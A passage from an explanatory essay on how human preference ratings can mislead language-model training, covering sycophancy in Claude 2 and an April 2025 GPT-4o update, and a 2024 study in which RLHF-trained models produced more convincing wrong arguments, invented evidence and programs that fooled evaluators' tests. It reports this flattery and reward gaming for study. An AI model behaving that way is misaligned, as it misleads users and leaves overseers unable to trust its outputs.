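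Preference training is not the only cause of sycophancy, since Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began. Some kinds of sycophancy then increased during training, but using the same reward model to select responses reduced others.

The crowdworkers in the misconception test didn't hold the false beliefs themselves. Users who do may be less pleased to be corrected. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, trained partly on users' reactions, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

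The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. User feedback probably made matters worse, because it can favour agreeable replies. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI gave no experiment isolating the effect of the thumbs data.

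Human feedback also contributed to the decision to release the update. OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block releases over such concerns even when user trials go well.

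In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o / OpenAI News 2025* (2025), OpenAI blamed GPT-4o's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how advice feels when the user reads it, which may be long before anyone knows whether the advice was good.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped an answer when a user objected, but every version with further training did so at least sometimes. When the user named an alternative, most of these further-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. The further training includes imitation as well as preference training, so this doesn't show that preferences alone are responsible.

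Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that existing work doesn't measure how people perceive sycophantic responses. It is therefore unclear how often users notice or mind a model's flattery.

### Convincing wrong answers

A model can also become more persuasive without becoming more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks with known answers. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one based on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. In the second task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote short programs.

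For programming, the team had too few human judgements to train a reward model. A pilot study found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward's correlation with human judgements was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between different people's judgements (0.63).

People then judged whether outputs from before and after training were correct. The 35 evaluators for the reading task, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes per question. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

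| Task and reward | Rise in share of outputs judged correct (points) | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | Evaluators' error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on two-option questions, which is worse than chance.

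Evaluators spent at least as much time checking outputs after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes for reading comprehension questions in both cases, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. But the trained model's errors were harder to find. Its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more convincing. Its programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, but often failed the first test an evaluator tried.

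Without correct answers to check against, the experiment would have looked like a success. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right both before and after training. Before training, raters accept 40 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. Afterwards, they accept 40 of the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones. Approval has risen from 60% to 70% only because raters accept more wrong answers, but someone who sees only the approval rate will conclude that the model has improved.

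As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness as the reward. Accuracy improved, and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general. The study used small models on difficult tasks, where learning to persuade may have been easier than learning to be right. The problem would probably be smaller for models that can readily find the correct answer.

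### Crowdworkers and experts

The answer key for the reading questions also came from human readers, in groups of three to five with no time limit. The evaluators' mistakes therefore show the limits of quick judgement more than those of human judgement in general.

The raters' expertise can also change the result. In the translation study, even automatic metrics agreed with linguists more closely than crowdworkers did. Readers without specialist training can be the right judges of whether a novel is enjoyable, but they may not notice that a translation has lost part of the original's meaning.

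Agreement among raters doesn't prove that they are right. Hosking and colleagues measured fairly good agreement on factual errors (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect), even though their crowdworkers seem to have missed most of them. Raters can agree because they miss the same errors. If two raters each report errors in 4% of outputs, they must agree on at least 92% of outputs, even if 20% contain errors. Adding raters who tend to make the same mistake doesn't correct it.

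### Differences in taste

Some disagreements have no right answer. The experts who compared research reports agreed less about the arts than about law, and Arena's voters sometimes prefer warm responses and sometimes insulting ones. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that one default personality can't suit all of the 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week.

Averaging raters' preferences can turn a modest majority into a nearly uniform style. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a warm answer and 40% prefer a plain one. With the KL penalty used for the Reddit summaries, a model that fully optimized the RLHF objective would write the warm answer more than 99.9% of the time, even if it originally wrote both equally often. Real training usually stops well short of this, but it still makes the warm answer more common.

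In an evaluation by similar raters, the trained model would win about 60% of comparisons with a model that always wrote plainly. Readers who saw only that win rate could miss that the trained model now gives two-fifths of people the style they like less. Reporting results separately for different groups would reveal the split. To serve both groups well, the model would need to learn who wants which style, for example from a user's instructions.

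### Training and testing on the same tastes

A model can also rise in public rankings by fitting one group's tastes more closely, even if the individual voters change. As of April 2026, Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, lets developers test several anonymous versions of a model before release. Arena also shares conversation data from these tests to help them improve their models.

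If a developer tests several versions and releases the one with the highest score, part of that score may be luck. Arena marks such scores as preliminary until it has collected enough new votes, which should reduce the effect of luck. But the new votes come from the same kind of user, so they won't correct for a version that suits Arena's users unusually well.

In April 2025, Arena said Meta had not made it clear enough that the experimental version of Llama 4 it entered was customised to optimise for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). This version dropped in the ranking when Arena controlled for tone, emojis and formatting, so its appeal to voters apparently came partly from style.

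### Better ways to use human judgement

Using new raters to judge a model doesn't help catch errors that most people make. In the reading experiment, one reward model learned from Chatbot Arena votes, and a different group evaluated the language model trained with it, but its answers still misled them. OpenAI's trial users also liked the sycophantic update, though not all of them had supplied the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used to train it.

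Experts with enough time can find faults that quick judgements miss, though their tastes may differ from those of the intended users. One solution is to ask the two groups different questions. For example, specialists can check a medical answer for errors, and patients can say whether they understood it. Combining both judgements into a single preference would hide whichever fault the raters weighed less.

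Researchers can also mix in hidden items with known answers and count how many wrong answers the raters accept. These items need to resemble the errors that matter, such as one serious mistake in a fluent, plausible answer. Hosking and colleagues used outputs written for a different request as an attention check, and crowdworkers rated them below the other output in the pair more than 97% of the time. The raters were clearly paying attention, but they still missed confident factual errors.

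Changing one feature of an answer gives better evidence about bias than a statistical correction afterwards. Researchers could show raters the same facts in a cautious and a confident tone, or the same answer with and without headings. If the ratings change, style must be responsible. Arena's statistical correction has to estimate the effect of style from answers that also differ in quality.

Evaluators can measure task outcomes instead of asking for opinions, for example by checking whether a program passes its tests or whether a user finishes a job without having to correct the model. In June 2026, Arena launched a ranking of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, based partly on behaviour such as file downloads and repeated attempts. Outcome measures also need testing. One of Arena's scores originally measured whether a model fixed a mistake after a user's correction,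 so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit. Arena changed the score in September 2026.

Asking judges a better question can improve their judgements. Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the conversations that Claude 2's reward model scored, and the same model, without retraining, then selected less sycophantic responses. The test used a reward model instead of people, but it suggests that some of the error came from what the judge was asked to value.

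### Would an overlap metric do better?

Even with these faults in human preferences, BLEU and ROUGE are not good replacements. Suppose a user says that bats are blind, and the reference reply is "no, bats are not blind". The sycophantic reply "yes, bats are blind" contains three of the reference's five words, so its ROUGE-1 recall is 0.6. The correct reply "that is a myth" scores zero. Overlap metrics also can't check whether a confident claim is true, and ROUGE recall can reward padding.

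The experiments identified raters' errors by comparing their judgements with answer keys, program tests and careful fact-checking. Developers can use such checks directly when they exist, but scoring a text by its overlap with a reference is not a substitute for a missing check.

One advantage of overlap metrics, as Wen and colleagues point out, is that their exploitation is often easier to notice. When a model exploits ROUGE, its outputs are often barely readable, so a developer can spot the problem by reading a few of them. A model that has learned to exploit human approval may produce outputs that look excellent to the developer too.
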